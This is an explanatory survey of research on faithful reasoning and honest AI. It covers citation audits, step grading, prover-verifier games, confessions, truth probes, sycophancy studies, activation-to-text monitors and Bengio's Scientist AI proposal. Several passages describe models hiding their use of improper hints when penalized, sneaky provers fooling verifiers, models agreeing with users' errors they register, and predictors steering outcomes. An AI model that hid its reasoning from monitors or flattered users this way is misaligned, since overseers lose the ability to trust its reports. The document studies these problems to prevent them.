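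Al Ameen compared the language models with a mostly rule-based system that also uses statistics and a small neural network, which marks passages but never generates text. The system records the passages and the rule it used to calculate each answer, so anyone can rerun the rule on those passages and get the same answer. The table covers the system's answers for which this rerun succeeded and the language models' answers whose quotations all appeared word for word in the cited records. The third column leaves out answers that the scoring program couldn't classify.

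| System | Answers backed by evidence | Share that were right | Right answers that the quotation established | The same, with more informative records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 233 | 49% | 30% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 204 | 56% | 3% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 397 | 50% | 27% | 74% |
| Mostly rule-based system | 54 | 93% | – | – |

The fourth column comes from an audit in which a judge saw the question, the answer and the cited records, but not the correct answer. Many right answers were guesses with an irrelevant quotation attached. For example, a model said that a company was not preparing to raise money and cited a sentence about last year's accounts. "No" is usually the right answer to such a question, but the records could hardly prove it because companies rarely announce that they are not raising money.

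The rule-based system decided only 2.6% of the questions, and it was right in 42 of those 45 cases. Rerunning the system shows that an answer follows from the passages under the rule, so the record of its reasoning is faithful, but the answer can still be false. For example, an earlier version gave a company's headcount as 400 because a passage said that salary letters were going to "around 400 of the team". The true number was 450, and the record made the faulty rule easy to find.

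The comparison also disadvantages the language models, because the records often didn't contain the answer. For 56 of the 128 questions, no system gave a correct answer for any company. For the last column, Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated 363 of the missing facts in plain prose, and the models' quotations became much more reliable. Mistral gave the right answer with a sufficient quotation for 254 of these facts. The rule-based system answered 106 of them correctly from evidence, including answers that don't meet its strictest standard.

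Even when a quotation is sufficient to support an answer, the model may have generated the answer first and found the quotation afterwards. Al Ameen proposes asking each question again with only the quotation as evidence and counting the answers that no longer follow. This test would be the citation equivalent of cutting the reasoning short.

### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

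Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to explain its reasoning faithfully. Young notes that in the 2025 Anthropic experiments, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to reward reasoning that looks good or to penalize reasoning that looks bad. But a model can avoid such a penalty by hiding the behavior instead of stopping it. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right by itself and 90% with improper hints, and a developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a hint:

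| Behavior | Average reward for correctness | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hint | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Use the hint and say so | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Use the hint and hide it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The third behavior earns the most reward, although the penalty was meant to encourage the first. The reasoning also becomes less informative. Suppose that before this training the model used a hint on 40% of questions and mentioned it three times out of four. If its reasoning didn't mention a hint, the chance that it had used one was $0.10/(0.10+0.60)$, or 14%. If the model still uses hints on 40% of questions after training but never mentions them, that chance rises to 40%.

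Raters who prefer tidy, confident explanations can unintentionally create the same incentive. A reward for the text is safer if it depends on something the model cannot improve by presentation alone, such as whether each step is correct.

### Grading each step

In step grading, people or a program mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and training rewards the correct steps. This catches a solution that reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel out, which training that grades only the final answer would reward in full. According to Young's summary, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that step grading worked better in mathematics than grading only final answers.

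The main drawback of grading each step is the labor, because a ten-step solution needs ten judgments instead of one. A grader is also more likely to mark a correct step as wrong in a long solution than in a short one, because each judgment is another chance for error.

Step grading rewards sound reasoning, even if that reasoning didn't produce the answer. A grader would have approved every step of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which described the method taught in school and left out the lookup table the model had used.

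### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Prover-verifier games also aim to produce reasoning that others can check, but the only labels they need are correct final answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could judge. A good verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions and reject every incorrect one, however persuasive.

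Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then learns two roles. The "helpful" role gives the highest reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores as likely to be correct, and the "sneaky" role gives it for an incorrect solution that the verifier scores the same way. The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses that the verifier can learn to correct in the next round.

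Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. Training only for correctness gave the highest accuracy, but people found the resulting solutions hard to evaluate. As training in the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler.

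The sneaky prover shows what can happen when convincing reasoning is rewarded without requiring a correct solution. The helpful prover had the same incentive to convince, but only a correct solution could earn its full reward. The method therefore needs training problems with known answers, and it may not help with the disputed questions for which readers most need clear reasoning.

The game also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy in the original results was about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. To address this, Kim and Lee use a solver that learns only to get answers right and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer.

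Kim and Lee tested this with Llama 2 7B on school mathematics. The solver alone got 57.0% right, the solver with a translator got 56.9%, and their version of the original game got 22.3%. They suggest that the original game may also lose accuracy because the prover can't reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

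They call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. The translation is not faithful in the sense used here, because the solver reached its answer before the translator wrote anything. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check a proof, but it makes the translation unreliable for finding out whether the solver relied on an improper hint, because the translator could replace that part with a respectable argument.

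### A confession with its own reward

In OpenAI's confessions method, the model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer.

The earlier penalty gave the model an incentive to hide its use of improper hints, and this method removes that incentive. A model that used an improper hint still gets 0.90 on average for its answers, and it now earns an extra reward for admitting what it did. In principle the method need not reduce accuracy, because the answer doesn't have to be easy to check. But the same weights produce both texts, so training one may affect the other.

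If the judge that assesses honesty can't tell whether the model used a hint, it may reward a confession that only sounds candid. A model also can't report a process it has no access to. Even in an honest confession, Claude 3.5 Haiku might still have described the school method of addition.

### Reading truth from internal activity

If a model's own account may be wrong, researchers can look for evidence inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers. To build a simple truth probe, a researcher records the activations $h$ for many true and false statements and takes the difference between the two averages:

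$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{true}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{false}), \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The truth direction $w$ is then (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages scores 4. A new statement with activations (2.6, 4) scores 5.2, which is above 4, so the probe classifies it as true. A confidence probe works similarly, but researchers train it on whether the model's past answers were right and convert its score into a probability. Good calibration on familiar questions may not carry over to others, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues found when they tested a probe.

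A probe may separate true from false statements by another feature that correlates with truth in its training examples. If the examples resemble "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", the probe may learn which names often appear together. It would then classify "Paris is not in Japan" as false, although it is true. It could also learn what most people believe, or what the writer of a passage believes. Researchers can test for some of these mistakes with negated statements and new topics, but they have no labels for questions that nobody can answer. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Scientist AI proposal tries to solve.

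A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Researchers test for this by removing or altering that information and checking whether the model behaves differently.

### How a truth direction can form

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a truth direction can still form. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so representing whether an earlier statement was true helps a model predict the next one.

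For example, suppose half of all documents are always accurate and the rest are right only 10% of the time. A model that ignores accuracy should assign a 55% chance to the next statement being true. After one true statement, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the document is accurate to 91%, and the chance that its next statement is true to 92%. After one false statement, the chance that the next is true falls to 10%. A model that keeps track of truth can therefore predict the next words much better.

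Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer model first memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and its activations began to separate true from false statements along a direction only much later. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models. If truth directions in real models form this way, they probably reflect what reliable-looking documents have in common, so a probe might classify a misconception as true if such documents repeat it.

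### Models that register an error and agree anyway

When a model agrees with a user's mistake, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation in 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. "Know" in the title means only that the models' activations contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones.

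Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Pandey then ranked them again using other facts, this time by how differently they responded when a user stated a right or a wrong belief. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance, so the models seem to process an error in similar ways whether it comes from a user or stands alone.

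In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the shared heads raised the rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy at judging separate statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. But since the model can judge statements without them, they can't be the only part of it that detects errors. The same test on Qwen3-8B is less informative, because that model's accuracy was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing.

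Training against sycophancy changed what the models said more than it changed this signal. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base but newer post-training, did so 3.5% of the time, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. In a more controlled experiment, Pandey trained two smaller models against sycophancy. Their sycophancy rates fell from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, but probes transferred about as well as before.

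Pandey tested that transfer by training probes on prompts that included users' beliefs, then using them to distinguish true statements from false ones. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for three models but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe with an AUROC near 0.85 might flag three quarters of false statements and a quarter of true ones. If 5% of statements were false, only about one in seven flagged statements would be false. Pandey estimates that a practical monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

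A factual truth probe can't reveal whether a model is flattering a user about politics or taste. When models agreed with users on contested questions, many of the same heads were involved, but the direction was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. Earlier researchers may have found little overlap between lying and sycophancy partly because they compared directions, whereas Pandey started by comparing heads.

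### Translating internal activity into words

A probe can answer only the question that a researcher trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more general tool, developed at Anthropic, that turns a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector $h$. A second, shorter copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ is close to the original, as measured by

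$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. Trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much of the activity but not all of it.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so a private code could score just as well. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model was processing, then penalized large departures from the style of those summaries.

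The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written anything. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the change worked only about half the time and some of the completions were odd.

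The descriptions have helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and this led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

But the tool can invent details. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods. Because a model writes these descriptions of a model's activity, they need the same kind of testing as a chain of thought.

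Lindsey judged in December 2026 that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and that translating its activity into text was more practical. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

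## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior

Most of the methods so far correct or check a model trained in the usual way. Scientist AI would replace that training. The system would estimate the probability that a statement is true and would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed it with colleagues in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal the same year.

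*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of Scientist AI. It contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments. Bengio and colleagues trace sycophancy and deception to "implicit agency", meaning goals that nobody chose to give a model. They argue that a model can pick up such goals by imitating people in pretraining and by pleasing raters in approval training. Sycophancy can appear before approval training begins, so a remedy probably has to change pretraining as well, as Scientist AI does.

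### Recording who said what

Before training, software would turn raw text into two kinds of record, a step called contextualization. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record when it is prefixed with "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025".

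The same treatment works for text that isn't a factual claim, such as "Hello!" or "Red is the best color". It also lets the system learn from disputes without first settling them, because people who disagree about whether a policy is unjust can agree that a certain politician called it unjust. The accuracy argument applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, and it doesn't guarantee that the system would find the right answer to moral questions.

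Whenever a source asserts a claim X, the truth of X becomes a latent variable, and the system has to give it a probability. Suppose a source asserts X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. If X had a prior probability of 50%, the assertion raises it to

$$P(X \mid \text{source asserts } X) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 73\%.$$

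Now suppose a thousand members of a club repeat X, and each would have done so with probability 0.9 whether or not X is true. Their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of X stays at 73%. An ordinary language model trained on the same thousand texts would become more likely to write X. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would learn from these claims mainly about the people who make them.

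The system would also treat a user's opinion as a record of what the user said and weigh it like any other evidence.

One objection is that nobody has written the program that sorts the text. Bengio and colleagues list what the sorting must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They reply that the program can treat doubtful text as a communication act, and that doing so is rarely wrong. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested a rough first version in which existing language models would label who said what and pick out uncontroversial facts, with some human supervision. Bengio said this was the plan.

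The project's examples suggest that the boundary between factual records and communication acts will be hard to draw. The paper defines factual records as only measurements, program outputs and proofs, and treats scientific theories as communication acts. Yet it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a factual record, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but they are conclusions from a great deal of evidence, and someone has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to include. If a false one were included, the system would assign it a probability of 1, which no later evidence could lower. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and suggest data-quality checks and more frequent abstention to limit the damage.

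### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. It is trained to approximate the posterior $P_n$. In principle, $P_n$ comes from starting with a prior over all possible causal models of the world and updating it on all $n$ records by Bayes' rule. A causal model is a program that specifies how each fact depends on others, and models with shorter descriptions get more prior probability.

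Nobody can carry out that calculation, so LawZero would train the network to approximate its result. The paper requires the training objective $J$ to be zero when $Q$ equals the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise, but doesn't write out a complete objective. "Honest" here means only that the system reports what the records and the prior imply, so an honest answer can be wrong if the records are misleading.

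A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the question, and the Predictor scores them. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close this winter, and the Explainer proposes "The last inspection found serious cracks". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.4. It gives closure a probability of 0.7 if there are cracks and 0.1 if there are none. The answer is then

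$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

With many intermediate statements, there are too many combinations to add up, so the software samples some and averages the results. Hu and colleagues sample reasoning chains in a similar way, but here each step is a claim with its own probability. When a communication act asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals, so the Predictor has to assign that claim a probability even in fields where the data contain hardly any factual records.

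A reader can dispute any of the three numbers in the bridge example. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.6, it would conflict with the 0.34, and training would penalize the inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty discourages the Predictor from giving a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion. The penalty has a real but limited effect, since Paleka and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate.

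The explanation also ends at the Predictor's own numbers. It faithfully shows how the 34% follows from the three inputs, but the 0.4 comes from a network whose workings nobody can read. If the Predictor answers directly, as the design allows, any statements listed beside the answer played no part in producing it.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems, where a weak but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful prover that nobody needs to trust. The comparison holds only if the Predictor, which acts as the verifier, is trustworthy, and unlike Lean's small kernel, it is a large network that learned its judgments from data.

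### Deciding whether to release an answer

Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what the user sees. The designers first describe a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer stays back. It withholds the answer when

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha,$$

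where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a limit that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%, but it gives a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm were 10% without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds by 1.35.

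This check is not fully independent, because the same network supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm. Small risks can also add up. With a limit of 0.05 per answer, the scaffold would release 200 answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If the effects add, the chance of disaster could go from 1% to 7%. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem, but their argument assumes that, with a perfect Predictor, the whole series of releases would stay within an overall limit. Anyone who builds the system would have to establish that.

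### A ban on learning from consequences

Under the proposal's central restriction, called consequence invariance, training may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of records, but never for what happens after someone acts on its answers.

| Training signal | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| How well the network explains the fixed records | Yes |
| Users' ratings of its answers | No |
| Choosing among saved versions by their fit to the fixed records | Yes |
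| Choosing among saved versions by their errors after release | No |
| Outcomes of its released forecasts, within the same training run | No |
| The same outcomes, added as ordinary records for a later run | Yes |

The fourth row is strict, even though users want accuracy after release, because a predictor that gains from future accuracy also gains from making the future easier to predict. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. Forecasting researchers' backtests avoid this problem because a forecast can't change an event that is already over. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would train on past events in this way.

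The rule allows queries to the Predictor about consequences, and the scaffold makes them for every answer. But the Predictor never gets a better score because one consequence occurred rather than another.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, based on symmetry. If the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, then swapping them must make no difference to training. In one example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and each forecast shifts the odds of the next step. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by biasing its forecasts. But the prior treats +5 and −5 alike, so a predictor with the required symmetry can't favor either. It could still steer the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry requirement applies to the training process rather than to each network it produces, because a partly trained network will almost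 certainly make some asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues admit that the property is difficult to test from outside.

### Predictions that cause their own outcome

Even a predictor with no goals affects the world if people read its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 50% or more, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct once published. Requiring calibration therefore doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, even though publishing the 90% forecast makes the bank much more likely to fail.

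The design handles this by treating publication as an intervention. The scaffold asks, for a possible figure $q$, what the probability would be if the system published $q$, and looks for a figure that satisfies

$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x, \text{the system publishes } q\bigr).$$

There are two solutions for the bank. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing a figure without regard to consequences, for instance the one that commits least about the future. The July paper allows the scaffold to choose the safer figure, here 10%, as long as it follows explicit rules that people can audit. The system as a whole therefore does influence events, and the proposal is meant to make that influence visible.

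Sometimes any forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 20% chance if it is 50% or more, because drivers then stay away. The paper's fallback is to choose the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 50%, which is 30 points too high.

The method also needs accurate answers about announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome, but these may teach the network little about a real bank run.

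### A criterion for overconfidence

The paper defines a standard of caution. For a chosen number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a question if

$$Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1-\rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

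| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at $\rho = 0.1$? |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | Yes |
| 97% | 92% | No |
| 94% | 60% | No |
| 2% | 15% | Yes |
| 50% | 99% | No |

The third row shows a serious error that doesn't count as a failure at this setting but would at $\rho = 0.3$. A cautious Predictor's failures must become vanishingly rare for every $\rho$ as training continues. The last row shows that the standard covers only overconfidence, and a system that answered 50% to everything would never fail.

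Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor meets this standard, assuming that its answers converge to the posterior with enough training. The conclusion follows from that assumption in two lines, so the proof doesn't establish how much training is enough or how cautious any particular network is. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, which nobody can compute outside small artificial problems. Developers could still score the Predictor's answers against real outcomes, as with any forecaster.

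The paper addresses the worry about limited data and computing power by leaving a margin for error. If the Predictor's answers are never off by more than 2 percentage points and the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the scaffold can safely accept any estimate below 3%. If they can be off by 10 points, even an estimate of zero isn't low enough. The developer therefore needs to know how large the error can be, but the paper leaves measuring it to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had a recipe for training the system to estimate its own error, but that estimate would need testing too.

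### The safety bound

If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, its safety would depend only on the posterior and the scaffold. A real network will always differ from the posterior in some way, and some of the possible differences might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the scaffold's check would raise the log-odds of the harmful event $H$ by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

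They sort all possible networks into bands by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks found in any band when the weights are random, before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The main theorem is that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

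The theorem holds because, in each band, the share of dangerous networks is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The share after training is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, and so is the average over bands. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The theorem allows this case because it requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite.

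So everything depends on the size of the two terms, which nobody has estimated. The authors state that neither is "directly computable in practice", but argue informally that both should be small.

The argument for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor is a safety check on a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of networks made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. An appendix reaches a similar conclusion geometrically, by treating a network's deviations from the posterior as a point on a sphere with one dimension for each question. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, they contain 1% of the squared deviation on average. If the harm required them to contain 5%, the appendix's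 formula puts the share of dangerous networks below $10^{-89}$, assuming all directions are equally likely.

Neither condition is likely to hold for a neural network, because what a network learns from one question changes its answers to similar ones. A network that underrates the danger of one kind of flattery may approve it in all 10,000 replies. If one network in a thousand has this fault, the share is $10^{-3}$. The paper describes the $10^{-20000}$ as only illustrative, and according to the appendix, its estimate can collapse if harmful deviations lie in directions that networks easily take. The paper also argues that such a systematic error should conflict with the network's other answers, and that training would penalize this conflict. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the penalty would be.

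The argument for $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence invariance removes any signal toward harm, so training could favor dangerous networks only by accident. This seems more plausible than the independence of errors, but training favors capable and coherent networks, and these might be dangerous more often than other networks with the same score.

The bound is also hard to test. Random networks almost never score as well as trained ones, so random sampling reveals little about the bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues propose that adversarial testers search narrow bands for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but an empty search would not confirm it.

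LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". In effect, those conditions include both terms being small. The bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The bound's standard for danger is the posterior, so a Predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the records contain no sign of that hazard.

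### Truth against a consistent falsehood

Bengio and colleagues base the accuracy argument on the stated assumption that true claims explain the records better than false ones do. Their reason is that a single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain reports from many unconnected sources, while a model without that fact needs a separate explanation for each source. A prior that favors short descriptions should therefore favor the model that includes it.

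*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a related idea on ordinary language models trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem in the main training set appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

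| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter texts get more probability. When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave more probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones, but the smaller models did not. The smaller models' very low figures are partly an artifact, because these models also give probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. No model gave more probability to correct solutions when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

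Larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, gave correct solutions a share of 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the model could learn the pattern, the share fell to between 43% and 45%, though the correct solution still got more probability than the wrong one that the pattern predicted. In an exception to the main result, correct solutions got a 56% share at 86 million parameters against a false rule that altered only the first multiplication. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

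These effects are smaller than those found with a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. By that measure, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability in 87% of cases. But if half the training solutions are correct and the errors are split evenly among ten forms, a model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution scores higher in every comparison. An earlier version of the paper relied on this measure. Krestnikov has since withdrawn three of that version's claims, including that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than a demonstrated cause.

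The experiments don't test Scientist AI, since these models had no information about sources and no variables for the truth of a claim. But a perfect Bayesian might do no better with the same data. If a true rule and a false one are equally simple and explain the records equally well, the posterior for each stays at 50%, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help anyone who needs to know which rule is true.

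Factual records could break the tie between a true explanation and a false one. In arithmetic, one executed calculation that is 99 times as probable under the true rule would raise that rule's probability from 50% to 99%. For a politician's motives or events in a closed country, there may be no such record, and a coordinated false story could remain probable. The theory partly excludes this case because it requires that nobody has selected the data to mislead.

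### Knowledge that the model doesn't report

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to get a model to report what its internal state implies rather than what a person would say. People supply the training labels. When they are right, a model that reports the truth gets the same score as one that reports what people would conclude, and they can't supply correct labels for the cases where they are wrong.

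Scientist AI is meant to reduce the problem by using a separate form for facts. A user can ask for the probability that X is true instead of the probability that someone would say X. The latent variables also have names in ordinary language, so the network can apply what it has learned about those words from other statements. A researcher training a probe can't rely on such names, because the directions inside a network are unlabeled.

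Naming a variable "X is true" doesn't guarantee that it represents whether X is true, though. In the example of the source, the records show only whether the source asserted X, which has a probability of 55% under the model. If we swap the two reliabilities, the source asserts X with probability 0.3 when the variable is on and 0.8 when it is off. The variable now means the opposite of its name, but the probability of an assertion is still 55%, so this source's records fit both versions equally well. In practice, the variable might come to mean something like "informed people accept X", which would fit most records very well.

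Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also appear in measurements, proofs, translations and contradictions, so a variable whose meaning has shifted should fit these other statements less well. This argument is convincing for claims close to something measurable, but less so for claims about intentions, where nearly all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing it by asking about the same claim in both forms and by checking whether answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated.

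Some knowledge may also have no verbal form. The paper acknowledges that a network could hold information that never appears in the Explainer's output, and that a hidden process could steer the network's answers while the explanations remain coherent. It describes this problem as only partially mitigated and uses the safety bound to argue that such a network would be rare. Bengio was more confident in the interview, saying that questions in natural language would get honest answers.

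### From predictor to agent

Most customers want AI that acts, so a predictor that only answers questions may not be competitive. Bengio proposes building an agent out of predictions. Software would query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then take that action. Wiblin raised an old criticism that this plan makes a safe predictor too easy to turn into an agent.

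Bengio agreed that the conversion is possible and wants it to preserve the safety properties. The main danger is that the part that chooses actions will find ones whose risk the Predictor underestimates. This can happen without any intent, because a search over a million actions for the one with the best predicted result tends to find such errors. Bengio would train this part and the Predictor together in one network and keep the choice of actions away from questions where the harm estimate is uncertain. The July paper's proof does not cover such agents.

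### Cost and timing

The mathematical guarantees apply only to a network trained from scratch. LawZero could instead fine-tune an existing model on contextualized data, which is much cheaper. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to try both to see whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. He said the models trained from scratch would have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Bengio expects training to take about as much compute as it does for an ordinary model of the same size, because the architecture and raw data would be the same. Using Scientist AI to monitor another model of equal ability would roughly double the compute needed, though he thinks a monitor specialized in harm could be smaller. The Explainer adds to the compute needed for each answer, since averaging over ten sets of five intermediate statements would take about 60 evaluations by the Predictor instead of one.

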